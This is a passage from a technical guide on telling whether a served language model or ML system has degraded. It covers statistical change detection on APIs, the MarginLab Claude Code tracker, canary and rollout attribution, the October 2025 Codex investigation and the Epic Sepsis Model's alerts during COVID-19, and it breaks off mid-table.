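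It is also hard to know how many of the 37 were real. Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't answer and two said they couldn't share details, though one of these, Nebius, added that it makes changes regularly. An operator running the same test on its own service could check the change log.

### Border inputs

Only 23% of the endpoints Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method from the same group that needs only the output tokens. It relies on *border inputs*, prompts for which two or more tokens are tied or nearly tied as the most likely.

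When two tokens are tied at a temperature of zero, the output varies between them, and even a tiny change to the model can make one of them win every time. If one token is clearly ahead, it stays ahead after a small change, so the output stays the same. The paper proves that as the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio of the best possible test grows without limit for nearly any small change if there is a tie, and shrinks to zero if there isn't. Rounding and variation between batches make exact ties common in practice, although in theory they should almost never occur. The method therefore depends on the same randomness that makes other tests harder.

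To find border inputs, the researchers send many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keep those that give more than one output. They use five of these prompts and record 50 replies to each as a reference. For each later check, they collect three new replies per prompt and measure how far the distribution of replies has moved from the reference.

With only three replies per prompt, if two tokens are evenly tied, all three replies will agree a quarter of the time even though nothing has changed. The chance of this happening on all five prompts at once is (1/4)⁵, or about one in 1,000, which would still cause about one false alarm every six weeks with hourly checks. When the researchers monitored real services, they checked once a day and counted a change only if the replies stayed different for at least four days.

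In laboratory tests on nine models, the method had an AUC of 0.9 and would cost $2.20 a year for hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices. The best alternative that did not use log probabilities had an AUC of 0.61 at the same cost. In 23 days of monitoring, the method found lasting changes on eight of 53 endpoints. The provider Together AI confirmed one of these changes in its public changelog. It had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion.

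Log-probability tracking is cheaper where it works, but the researchers found border inputs on 78% of the 131 endpoints they searched. The operator may need to find new border inputs after each change, since the old ties may have disappeared.

### Changes that do no harm

A sensitive test will detect many changes that no user would mind. On one endpoint, log-probability tracking flagged a change in which the tokens looked different but their probabilities were the same. Chauvin and colleagues think the provider made a superficial change to the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens.

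Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) describe another monitor in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*. Every few hours, it sends a fixed set of prompts in 800 short requests. It turns each reply into a vector, measures how far the replies to each prompt have moved since the baseline, and uses random splits to test whether chance could explain the total change. It then combines the evidence over time with a method that accounts for repeated testing. In trials, it detected a change of model, serving software or numerical precision at the next check, but took 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

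In December 2025 this monitor flagged a change at the provider Parasail. The company confirmed that a machine had failed and that it had switched hardware providers. The alarm was correct, but it didn't show that the answers had become worse. Redirecting requests to a better model would also set off the monitor, probably more strongly than many real faults.

Some services vary so often that a detected change means little. In November 2025, nearly every check of Kimi K2 at the provider DeepInfra counted as a change, while the endpoint run by the model's maker, Moonshot, was completely stable. Before relying on such a monitor, an operator should run it for a while on an unchanged system to see how often it raises false alarms.

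### A daily test of Claude Code

To tell whether a change did harm, the operator needs a way to score the replies, such as a probe set with known right answers. The best-known public example is the Claude Code tracker run by MarginLab, which has no ties to the makers of the leading models. MarginLab started it after Anthropic's postmortem on the bugs of 2025. Those bugs had gone unnoticed inside the company for too long, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*.

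Every day MarginLab's tracker runs Claude Code on 50 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-Bench Verified. The public set has 731 tasks in four programming languages, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. MarginLab always uses the latest release of Claude Code, according to its statement quoted by qwesr123 in *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*. A fall in the score could therefore come from the model, the servers or Claude Code itself. This suits users, who get all three together, but an engineer looking for the cause would also want a second test that uses a fixed version of Claude Code.

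Fifty tasks a day are too few to detect anything but a disaster. If Claude Code normally solves 58% of the tasks, the 95% margin for one day is

1.96 × √(0.58 × 0.42 / 50) = 13.7 points.

A score anywhere from about 44% to 72% would be unremarkable. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from p₀ to p₁ at the usual 5% level, the number of runs must be about

n = [(1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]².

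Detecting a fall from 58% to 54% takes about 1,200 runs, or 24 days. The table shows what the tracker could detect over different periods.

| Period | Runs | 95% margin | Fall with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 50 | 13.7 points | 19.5 points |
| One week | 350 | 5.2 points | 7.4 points |
| Four weeks | 1,400 | 2.6 points | 3.7 points |

MarginLab's own thresholds are similar. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* gives them as 13.8, 4.8 and 2.3 points.

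This calculation assumes the 58% is exact. If it was estimated from an equal number of earlier runs, the tracker needs about 2,400 runs before the fall and 2,400 after it, or 48 days of each.

However, the formula also treats every run as a toss of the same coin. This overstates the noise if the tasks are the same every day, because some tasks are so easy or so hard that the result hardly ever changes. In the experiments of Bjarnason and colleagues, 500 coin tosses with DeepSWE-preview's 34.4% success rate would have given a standard deviation of 2.1 points between runs, but the actual figure in one of the harnesses was 1.5 points, which is about half the variance. If Claude Code behaves similarly, 600 runs, which still take 12 days, would be enough to detect the fall to 54% from a known baseline.

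### The January 2026 alert

In late January 2026, the Hacker News user who posted the tracker reported that it showed a statistically significant fall of about 4% over the previous month. Many readers had felt that Claude Code was getting worse, and some took the reported fall as proof. Others objected to the statistics. The discussion is available on frontpage, a site that republishes Hacker News threads.

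One reader, goldenarm, called the daily threshold of 14 points meaningless and wanted longer periods or more samples. Another, ofirpress, who co-authored SWE-bench, recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day. That would be 1,500 to 3,000 runs, enough to detect a four-point fall within a day. MarginLab's developer put the cost of 50 runs at $100 to $150 at normal API prices, so the larger test would cost $3,000 to $9,000 a day.

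Another reader pointed out that the old and new scores are both uncertain, and that the tracker seemed to allow for only one of them. The tracker's graph began on January 8, so by January 29 it would have covered about 1,100 runs. A score of 54% on 1,100 runs is 2.7 standard errors below a baseline of 58% if that baseline is known exactly, which is strong evidence of a decline. If the baseline also came from 1,100 runs, the gap is only 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold. The tracker also tested daily, weekly and monthly scores and kept repeating the tests, which makes a false alarm more likely.

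The SWE-bench co-author also suggested that overloaded servers might explain some of the variation. Several readers replied that a tracker should detect worse answers from overloaded servers. They were right, because the servers are part of the served system. But if quality depends on load, one test a day at a fixed hour will give a poor estimate of average quality, so the operator should spread the runs over the day.

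A member of the Claude Code team then thanked the tracker's supporters for the report and said that Anthropic had found a fault in the harness. The company had introduced the fault on January 26 and rolled it back on January 28. The tracker probably had not caught this fault, which could have affected at most three daily tests. To pull a 22-day average down from 58% to 54% on its own, the fault would have had to lower the score on those three days to about 29%, or to 18% for a 30-day average. A drop that large would have been obvious from a single day's result, but readers described a graph that moved up and down.

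A fault that lowered scores by ten points for three days would have lowered the 22-day average by only 1.4 points. So the harness fault may have contributed to the fall, but most of the fall must have come from chance or from some other change during the month. The tracker was also poorly suited to catching the fault at the time. With 150 runs over three days, it had an 80% chance of detecting a fall only if scores dropped by at least 11 points.

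### What an unchanged score leaves open

On April 6, 2026, StanAngeloff noted in *Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates* that the tracker's status was "Nominal". Two of the problems that Anthropic later confirmed, the lower default reasoning effort and the bug that deleted earlier reasoning, were active that day. The bug occurred only after a session had been idle, so a test that works through each task without pausing can't trigger it, however many tasks it runs. The lower reasoning effort may well have affected the tests, but Anthropic had measured only a slight loss, which could easily have been smaller than the tracker's margin.

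The word limits Anthropic added later that month are a clearer case of a loss too small for the tracker to detect. The tracker would have made only about 200 runs while the limits were in force, giving a margin of error of about seven points, and Anthropic eventually measured a drop of 3%.

A probe can also measure the wrong quality. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) cites a study by Pandey of a system whose accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five test periods while the variety of its outputs shrank by a factor of 6.5. Users who wanted several different suggestions would have noticed at once. First-token tests can also fail to detect that a provider has shortened replies by raising the probability of the token that ends them, because the first token may stay the same.

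Even if a probe uses the right kind of request, it may not reach the faulty part of the system, because sticky routing can keep sending one account's requests to a healthy server. The operator should therefore send probes from several accounts and regions, through the public product that customers use.

A provider could also recognize an outside monitor's test requests and give them special treatment. MarginLab's developer said that its tracker used an ordinary $200-a-month subscription, although one Hacker News user assumed that it paid by the token and suggested that Anthropic therefore had no reason to save money on it. An operator testing its own service has no reason to cheat, but it could accidentally give its test requests special treatment by running them on separate servers or letting them skip the queue.

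The best additions to a probe set come from past failures. A useful new probe after the deletion bug, for example, would be a task resumed after a long break. The operator should keep the old probes and score them separately, because adding new ones can change the overall average even if the model hasn't changed.

### Checking the grader

If the probe score falls, the cause may be the grader. The judge model may have changed, or a software update may have broken the automated tests that check the code. The operator can find out by storing every reply to the probe set with its original grade and later regrading some of them.

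Suppose the office assistant got 433 of 500 probe questions right in March (86.6%) and 390 right in May (78.0%). The operator regrades the stored March replies with the May grader, which marks only 413 correct (82.6%).

| | March grader | May grader |
|---|---|---|
| March replies | 86.6% | 82.6% |
| May replies | | 78.0% |

The March replies did not change, so the stricter grader explains four points of the fall. The other 4.6 points are the difference between the March and May replies under the same grader. If the March grader is still available, the operator can fill in the empty cell by running it on the May replies, then check whether the difference is similar.

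Regrading needs fewer examples than comparing two separate samples, because most verdicts will be the same both times. Suppose the grader changed its verdict on 30 of the 500 replies, 25 from right to wrong and five from wrong to right. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a difference of 20 would be 3.7 standard errors from zero. The same four-point gap between two separate samples of 500 would be only 1.8 standard errors from zero. An LLM judge will change a few verdicts at random even when it hasn't been altered, so the sign of a real change is the imbalance between the two directions. Regrading doesn't show which version of the grader was right. That takes human labels, like those in the fixed set that Li proposes.

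A score that stays the same can also be wrong. Bajaj uses the term *evaluation blindness* for when a system is failing but every measurement in use looks normal, and points out that this is bound to happen when the measuring part itself has failed. For example, the probe program might save replies to avoid paying for them twice, then keep grading the saved copies after the live system has broken. Regrading wouldn't reveal this, because the grader is working correctly. The operator can catch it by occasionally running the probe on a system known to be worse, such as a smaller model or the same model with less time to think, and checking that the score falls.

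## Comparing versions and groups of requests to find a fault

A probe set can show that the served system has changed, but not whether the change explains users' problems. To find out, the operator has to compare the new version with an old one on the same real requests, which is easiest while both are running.

### Old and new versions side by side

With a concurrent control, the operator sends a random share of users to the new version and the rest to the old one. Unusual requests then reach both versions, so the difference between their error rates directly measures R(f₁, p₁, q₁) − R(f₀, p₁, q₁), the part of any rise in errors that comes from the change to the system.

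Suppose in April the office assistant's users ask for more formulas, and an update also makes the formulas worse. The old version would get 84.48% of April's requests right and the new one 81.44%. For an 80% chance of detecting that gap, people would have to grade about 2,400 answers from each version. If users have already complained about formulas, grading about 460 formulas from each version would be enough, because the gap on formulas alone is 8.7 points.

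The split has to be random, because people who volunteer for a new version often use the product more heavily than others, so their requests differ from the start. The operator should also assign whole users or conversations, because a person's second message depends on the first answer. This dependence can also make the two groups' later messages differ, so the fairest comparison is between first answers or between whole conversations. Running the same version in both groups for a few days will show whether the split itself produces a difference between the groups.

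Software engineers call the small group with the new version a *canary*. Google has a central service that uses canaries to evaluate hundreds of thousands of changes a day, including new programs, settings and data sets. The tool that makes a change applies it to part of a system, then has the central service compare that part with an unchanged part over the same period. Each check tests whether the canary is significantly worse on one measurement, such as the crash rate. If any check fails, the whole evaluation fails, and the tool can stop or reverse the change, or call an engineer. The service doesn't return p-values, because Google didn't want every team to invent its own rule for interpreting them.

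Google's service also looks for damage outside the canary. If the canary is a new front end, the service compares the back-end servers that receive the canary's traffic with those that receive ordinary traffic. To avoid false alarms, it learns which checks often fail for a given program and ignores those failures. But if engineers keep retrying a harmful change, the service will eventually treat the harm as normal. Some engineers have also overruled a correct "fail" verdict and released a broken version.

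Google's service needs at least five minutes of data, which is plenty to measure the crash rate of a busy server. The office assistant handles 100,000 requests a week, so a canary with 5% of the traffic would receive two or three requests in five minutes. Collecting 2,400 of the canary's answers to grade would take more than three days. The measurements also have to reflect the quality of the answers. The A/B test of GPT-4o had a concurrent control and correctly showed that users liked the new version, but it didn't measure sycophancy.

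A control can reveal faults only in the parts that differ between the two versions. If both versions receive their requests through the same faulty router, their scores fall by the same amount. An operator who saw this could wrongly conclude that the users had changed.

### Matching failures to rollouts by time and place

Large services make many changes at once, so a single old-against-new comparison may not be enough. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Gandalf*, describe how Microsoft handles this in Azure, its cloud service, where engineers start more than 300 rollouts on a typical day. Gandalf monitors ordinary software, such as operating systems and the programs that manage virtual machines. It exploits the fact that a rollout reaches different machines at different times, so some machines always serve as a control for others until the rollout is complete. It works as follows:

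1. Group similar error messages into types of fault. Forecast each type's normal hourly count from the past 30 days, and look for counts more than four standard deviations away from the forecast.
2. For each fault on a machine, count a vote for every component that the machine received before the fault, and a veto for every component that it received within 72 hours after it.
3. Give each component a score for timing, S = Σ wᵢ ln((Pᵢ − B + 1) / (B + 1)). B is the number of vetoes, and Pᵢ is the number of votes within one hour, 24 hours, 72 hours or the whole time since the rollout. The weights wᵢ are 8, 4, 2 and 1, so faults soon after a rollout count most.
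4. Of all the machines with the fault, calculate the share that received the component in the period under study. Drop the component if the share is below 80%.
5. Attribute the fault to the remaining component with the highest timing score, after reducing the scores of older rollouts.
6. Stop the rollout if a classifier trained on past cases judges that the fault affects enough machines and customers.

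Suppose the fault appears 40 times in the hour after an update reaches some machines. If it appeared four times in the three days before the update, the first term of the score is 8 × ln(37/5), or about 16. If it appeared 30 times in those three days, the term is 8 × ln(11/31), or about −8, because the fault was already common.

The test of place helps to separate a bad update from unusual requests. Suppose an update has reached 20% of machines when customers begin to send requests that crash some of the machines. About 20% of the crashed machines will have the update, far below the threshold, even if the crashes began minutes after the rollout. Once the update has reached every machine, the test no longer helps. Li and colleagues report that adding the test of place raised Gandalf's precision by 77%, and that leaving out the vetoes lowered precision by 8.7%.

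Precision is the share of stopped rollouts that were really bad, and recall is the share of bad rollouts that Gandalf stopped. For software on the machines that run customers' programs, Gandalf had a precision of 92.4% and a recall of 100%, where 100% means that no bad rollout caused a major outage during the eight months studied. For the services that manage those machines, Li and colleagues report a precision of 94.9% and a recall of 99.8%. But they also say that Gandalf raised 39 alarms there, two of them false, and missed two real problems. It therefore caught 37 of 39 bad rollouts, which is a recall of 94.9% by the usual definition. The reported 99.8% seems to be the share of more than 1,200 regional rollouts in which Gandalf missed nothing.

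Gandalf can also attribute a fault to the update that triggered it instead of the one that caused it. In one case, a faulty update deleted an important folder, which did no harm until a later update tried to use it. Gandalf attributed the resulting faults to the later update. An operator can make the same mistake with a latent fault in a language model. Anthropic's engineers, for example, could have made it by blaming the load-balancing change.

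The method works only when a fault leaves a recognizable trace. A language model can give a fluent wrong answer without producing an error message, so its operator would have to collect other signs of a fault, such as unexpected characters, generated code that fails its tests, or complaints linked to particular servers.

When there is no control, Kumar, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Praxium*, use the healthy period before each software installation to predict how the measurements would have continued without it. They then pick the installation with the largest effect among those followed by a significant departure from the prediction. The method did well in 75 trials on a test application, but the researchers had caused all the problems by installing software. In real use, a surge of demanding requests that happened to follow an installation could be mistaken for its effect.

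### A two-by-two replay

If nobody kept a control running, the operator may still be able to restore an old version and run stored requests through both it and the current version. This takes four tests, because each version has to answer requests from before and after the trouble began. The table gives invented results for a system whose accuracy has fallen from 90% to 80%.

| Version and requests | Fault only | Input shift only | Both |
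|---|---|---|---|
| Old version, old requests | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Old version, new requests | 90% | 80% | 86% |
| New version, old requests | 80% | 90% | 88% |
| New version, new requests | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The top and bottom rows show what the operator saw on the dashboard and are the same in every column, so only the middle rows distinguish the causes. Accuracy depends only on the version in the first column and only on the requests in the second. In the third, the new requests are harder, and the old version scores four points lower on them. The new version's fault lowers accuracy by two points on the old requests and six on the new ones, so it mostly affects the kinds of request that have become more common. Returning to the old version would recover ten points in the first case, none in the second and six in the third.

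As with regrading stored replies, running both versions on the same requests takes fewer examples than comparing separate samples.

The operator can also use the old version's score on the old requests to check the replay. If the system scored 90% in March and the restored version now scores 85% on the same requests, the replay has not reproduced the conditions in March. The grader may have changed, some right answers may have changed, or the operator may have restored only part of the old system.

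Restoring a model's weights doesn't restore the old harness, system prompt, serving software, chips, search index or external tools. In spring 2026, an earlier copy of Claude's weights would have performed just as badly in the faulty version of Claude Code. Replaying requests on lightly loaded test servers would probably not have revealed Claude's token-selection bug, which appeared only with certain batch sizes. The operator should restore as much of the old system as possible, then replace one part at a time with its current version until accuracy falls.

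Conversations are harder to replay than single requests, because the recorded user can't react to new answers. Suppose a user asked for a spreadsheet formula, the old version asked which column held the dates, and the user replied "column C". If the new version guesses the column without asking, it will still receive "column C" as the next message, which makes no sense after its reply. The operator can instead give both versions the recorded conversation up to some point and grade only the next answer. But then neither version continues from its own earlier mistakes, so a fault that builds up over many turns may not show. For coding tasks, it is better to restore the original files and let each version do the whole job.

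The fault may also have changed the requests. People who get a bad formula often rephrase the question and try again, so the logs from a faulty month will contain more requests for formulas, and harder ones. A replay would correctly show that the requests had become harder, even though users wanted the same things as before. Using only the first request of each conversation removes some of this effect.

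### Holding the model fixed while the harness changes

In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 35 releases of one harness, Qwen Code, a coding agent from the Chinese company Alibaba. They ran every release with the same open model, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct, on their own server. Each release attempted 50 tasks from SWE-Bench Verified twice, with ten minutes for each attempt.

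The share of tasks solved ranged from 23% to 39%, with an average of 30.5% and no significant trend. Some of the spread was chance. The two attempts at a task gave different results 12.3% of the time, which implies a standard error of about 2.5 points for each release. If all 35 releases were equally good, their scores would typically span about 10 points, but they spanned 16. So the harness probably did affect accuracy, but by less than the full 16 points between the best and worst releases.

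The rise in token use is much clearer. The first nine releases used about 391,000 tokens per task on average, and the latest ones about 668,000. Later releases began with a prompt about 8% longer and went through 18% more rounds with the model. Each round sends the whole conversation again, so these increases compound. In one case, a release used 52% more tokens per task than the one from the day before, while the share of tasks solved stayed at 26%. The researchers trace this increase to new search tools and a new way of presenting tool results to the model. Both changes had passed all the project's automated tests.

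Someone using Qwen Code with a paid service could easily have blamed the model for these changes. Ben Sghaier and colleagues note that users of coding agents usually blame the model when an update makes things worse. Many of these programs update themselves, and Qwen Code averaged ten releases a week, including trial versions. An operator therefore has to keep the harness version fixed when comparing models, and keep the model fixed when comparing harness versions.

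The researchers also looked for the riskiest parts of the harness to change. Results got worse most often after changes to the code that communicates with the model and the code that decides what the model sees. Changes to security features were consistently safe or neutral. This is a correlation in one project, and a security change later turned out to have caused a serious fault in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

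### How often the model is to blame

Records of past failures can help an engineer decide where to look first. In *How ML Breaks*, Papasian and Underwood (2020) drew on almost 15 years of experience to study outages in one of Google's largest and oldest machine-learning pipelines. They found that most outages had little to do with machine learning and more to do with running a program across many computers. In *Demystifying ML in Production*, McGlohon (2021) reports that about 30% of the outages in the study were inherent to machine learning and 40% to distributed systems. Typical causes were badly tested rollouts, overloaded servers and unexpected interactions between systems.

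In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) examined incidents at Microsoft between June 2020 and February 2024. Poor or invalid output accounted for 14.5% of the serious incidents, and the rest were slow or failing services and failed deployments. People rather than automatic monitors detected 38.3% of incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. False alarms were also more common in generative AI services (11.0% compared with 3.8%).

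The repair often reveals little about the cause. Code bugs caused 21.5% of the serious incidents that Chen and colleagues studied, but only 7.6% of the repairs changed code, because engineers under time pressure preferred quicker remedies such as a rollback. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) found that operational measures or automatic recovery resolved most of the serious incidents in a large language-model service. A defect may remain even after restarting a server ends the trouble.

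These records are a reason to check the surrounding software first when a service suddenly gets much worse. They are less useful for explaining a slow rise in complaints. Companies open incidents when something has visibly failed, so the records will contain few cases where users only began asking for harder things.

### The Codex investigation of October 2025

OpenAI faced such a slow rise in complaints in autumn 2025. In the weeks after it launched a new model, GPT-5-Codex, on September 15, more and more people said that Codex had become worse. One user wrote in a post on the company's forum, *Codex is rapidly degrading*, that the web version had been outstanding until mid-September, but that about two thirds of tasks had since hung or failed.

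Neither OpenAI's own use of Codex nor its main product statistics showed a decline. The company still assigned some of its best engineers to the problem full-time, according to *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), the Codex team's account of the investigation. For a week, one group worked only on proposing possible causes and testing them one at a time.

The engineers first improved the program's feedback command so they could trace a reported conversation through OpenAI's systems to the exact hardware that produced the answers. They were soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day. OpenAI also moved all its staff to the same setup as its customers.

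The engineers then removed more than 60 *feature flags*, switches that turn pieces of code on or off for some users, and began removing 80 more. Each independent on-off flag doubles the number of possible configurations, so removing them made the system much easier to understand. But if removing dozens of flags had stopped the complaints, the engineers might not have known which flag was responsible.

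OpenAI's engineers looked for differences between groups of requests in two ways. They used a statistical model to relate the rate at which users kept using Codex to the model, program version, operating system, time of day, servers, hardware and subscription. They also ran evaluations on each type of hardware. Some older hardware did slightly worse in the evaluations, and the statistical model gave some support to this, so OpenAI stopped using that hardware. The evaluations are the better evidence because every type of hardware received the same tests, whereas people may stop using Codex for many reasons.

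The engineers also evaluated every version of the Codex program from 0.40 onwards. They found no decline, and version 0.45 did equally well with about 10% fewer tokens. Neither web search nor two months of changes to the prompts made the results worse. They reviewed more than 100 code changes to the interface between Codex and the model, and compared the exact tokens that different versions sent. The only difference was two extra line breaks, which had no effect on performance.

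The investigation found several smaller problems.

| Finding | Main source | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly worse results on some older hardware | Hardware | Removed the hardware |
| Answers that changed language in mid-sentence | Bug in the code that restricts the next token | Prepared a fix |
| More sessions with repeated summaries of earlier work | Harness and changed use | Improved the summaries and added a warning |
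| Deleting and recreating files after a failed edit | Model's behavior | Planned limits on risky edits, and better models |
| Retrying tasks with ever longer time limits | Model's behavior | Work on future models |
| More external tools connected to Codex | Changed use | Advised simpler setups |

The language bug affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions, so an evaluation of 400 sessions would have contained at most about one example. The bug also shows how a fault can create an unusual input. Codex limits which tokens the model may choose so that its output follows a required format. The bug produced sequences of tokens unlike those the model had learned from, and the model sometimes continued in another language. In one example, an English explanation of some code switched to Korean. An out-of-distribution detector could have flagged such a sequence even though the user had asked for nothing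 unusual.

The summaries, which OpenAI calls *compaction*, mix a fault with changed use in another way. When a conversation nearly fills the space available, Codex asks the model to summarize it, clears the conversation and continues from the summary. Evaluations showed that quality fell with each compaction in a session. A growing share of sessions used compaction, although session length had hardly changed. OpenAI believes the feature itself encouraged the new behavior. This would show up as an input shift in a replay with old and new requests, even though a change to the product helped cause it.

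Tibo concluded that no single large problem explained a consistent decline, and that a combination of changed behavior and smaller faults was more likely. OpenAI did not publish how much each cause had reduced quality, so it is impossible to tell whether together they explain the complaints. The investigators had also missed at least one serious fault.

### The fault that the investigation missed

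On January 8, 2026, a user named johnzfitch reported that Codex was removing environment variables whose names begin with LD_ or DYLD_. These settings tell programs where to find shared libraries of code. Without them, a program run by Codex might fail to find a fast mathematics library or the software for the graphics processor. Often it then used something much slower instead of stopping with an error.

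johnzfitch, in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, traced the problem to a security change that OpenAI's engineers had merged on September 30, 2025, and released the next day in version 0.43. In a test with one mathematics library, a calculation that should have taken 0.239 seconds took 2.71, or 11.3 times as long. The user reports that some work on graphics processors became 100 to 300 times slower. OpenAI merged a fix within a day. In the release notes for version 0.80, OpenAI confirmed slowdowns of more than ten times and thanked the user.

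The fault was therefore present throughout the October investigation. It was hard to find because it affected only people whose computers relied on these variables. Codex removed them without warning, before its main program and most of its logging had started, and they still looked correct in the user's own terminal. The code for OpenAI's fix shows that debug builds, the versions programmers use to look for errors, had skipped the security step, so an engineer who tried to reproduce the problem in one would have found nothing wrong. According to the accompanying note, OpenAI had added the step as a precaution, not to solve a known security problem.

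The fault can't explain the earliest complaints, which began about two weeks before version 0.43, but it could explain some of the later reports that tasks took too long. In October, the engineers noticed Codex retrying tasks with longer time limits and attributed this to the model's persistence. For users with the missing variables, the programs that Codex ran were slower, so a longer limit may have been a reasonable response. Nobody has published an estimate of how many people the fault affected.

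OpenAI had evaluated versions from before and after the change, which would normally be a good way to find such a fault. But those evaluations could reveal this one only if the test computers also relied on the missing variables. The user johnzfitch needed a much smaller comparison, which was to run the same calculation on an affected computer with and without the variables and check which variables reached the programs that Codex started.

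## Finding out whether unusual inputs are causing errors

An operator may run the probe set, compare versions and find no fault, even though the inputs have clearly changed. The change may be harmless, it may have exposed a limit of the model, or the right answers may have changed too. Detectors of unusual inputs can't distinguish between these cases, so someone has to find out the right answers for at least some of the new inputs.

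### The Epic Sepsis Model in spring 2020

The Epic Sepsis Model scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score is high. Epic Systems, which makes hospital records software, released it in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In April 2020, between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused the alerts because nurses said there were too many.

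In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's. They counted at most one alert per patient per day and aligned the hospitals by the week of their first COVID-19 case.

| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
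| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Four weeks after | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so many of the healthier patients were missing. Their absence can raise the share of patients with an alert, because it shrinks the total, but it can't raise the number of alerts. If none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, the remaining 6,634 patients would have produced the same 953 alerts a day as before, a rate of 14%. The actual number three weeks after the first case was 1,363, so at least 410 alerts a day need another explanation. If the missing patients had been as likely as anyone else to set off an alert, the rest would have produced only 622, leaving 741 to explain.

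The timing also supports this explanation. In the two weeks after the first case, the number of patients fell by 30% and alerts rose by 13%. Over the next three weeks, the number of patients fell by only 5% while alerts rose by 44%. Most of the extra alerts therefore came after the main drop in patient numbers, presumably as very sick COVID-19 patients took some of the beds. More than a quarter of the patients hospitalized in the first wave died or had to move to intensive care. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so its scores would have changed if doctors gave them to many COVID-19 patients as a precaution.

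None of this shows whether the model made more mistakes per alert. If 20% of alerts were right in both periods, the 24 hospitals would have had 762 false alerts a day before the pandemic and 1,090 three weeks into it. Nurses would have had good reason to complain, even though the model's alerts were as accurate as before.

Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy and wrote only that the extra alerts *could* have come from dataset shift. Later accounts are less careful. The review *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma* describes a sepsis system that hospitals had to deactivate during the pandemic because it could not adapt to changing patient demographics. That explanation may be true, but alert counts can't establish it.

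It is also unclear what the right answers were. Sepsis is organ damage from the body's response to a severe infection, and a virus can cause it, but many hospitals' sepsis procedures assume a bacterial infection. Many of the alerts for COVID-19 patients may have been right if an alert means "this patient is in danger". But if it means "treat this patient for bacterial sepsis", the right answers had changed, because the same vital signs could call for a different answer in April than in January.

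### What later studies measured

There is good evidence that the model itself had limits. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three independent studies of the sepsis model and found an AUROC of 0.65, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The results varied greatly between hospitals. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, the model reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases, but in only 63% when given only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis. A model that depends heavily on clinicians' suspicion may do badly when clinicians change their habits.

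Epic released a second version in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems between 2023 and 2025 (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). The old version kept running silently, so both versions scored the same patients. To compare them fairly, the researchers set each version's alert threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

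| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, lowest and highest health system | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The new version was better at every site. But these patients came years after the first wave, so the results can't show whether version 1 failed in spring 2020.

The model's accuracy depends on which patients a hospital treats. Version 2 did worst at Michigan, where 39% of sepsis cases began in the emergency department, and better at Emory in Atlanta, where 72% did. The researchers think the model is better at predicting infections that people bring with them than infections that develop in hospital, which are more complicated. If so, its accuracy would fall at a hospital that stopped admitting emergency patients, even though nothing had malfunctioned.

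Their study also shows two ways labels can be wrong. A computer rule counted patients as septic only if doctors had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, so it missed septic patients whom doctors never treated. An alert might also prompt a doctor to order both, which would make the alert look right. This second problem is less of a worry because the researchers found no rise in recorded sepsis after the new version arrived.

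The measured accuracy of a model's alerts also depends on whether an operator counts patients or individual scores. At the Oregon hospital, 26% of flagged patients developed sepsis at some point in their stay, but only 2% of the individual scores above the threshold were followed by sepsis within four hours. An operator who counted patients one month and scores the next would see a sharp drop even if the model's performance had not changed.

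### Labeling a random sample from each group

An operator who wants to know whether unusual inputs are causing errors can do the following:

1. Divide the inputs into groups, using facts known before the model answered, such as a patient's ward or the type of request. Give any kind of input that used to be rare or absent a group of its own. A detector of unusual inputs can suggest groups.
2. Draw a random sample from every group, for both the earlier period and the current one. Include inputs that nobody complained about.
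3. Have people determine the right answers by the same rule for both periods, preferably without seeing the model's output.
4. Compare the error rates within each group.
5. Use each group's share of the total to calculate how much of the overall change comes from the mix of inputs and how much from changes within groups.

The table applies this to invented figures for a hospital's sepsis alerts. It counts an alert as right if the patient had bacterial sepsis.

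| Source of the alert | Share of alerts before | Share now | Right before | Right now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency department, no COVID-19 | 60% | 25% | 30% | 30% |
| Wards, no COVID-19 | 40% | 25% | 20% | 14% |
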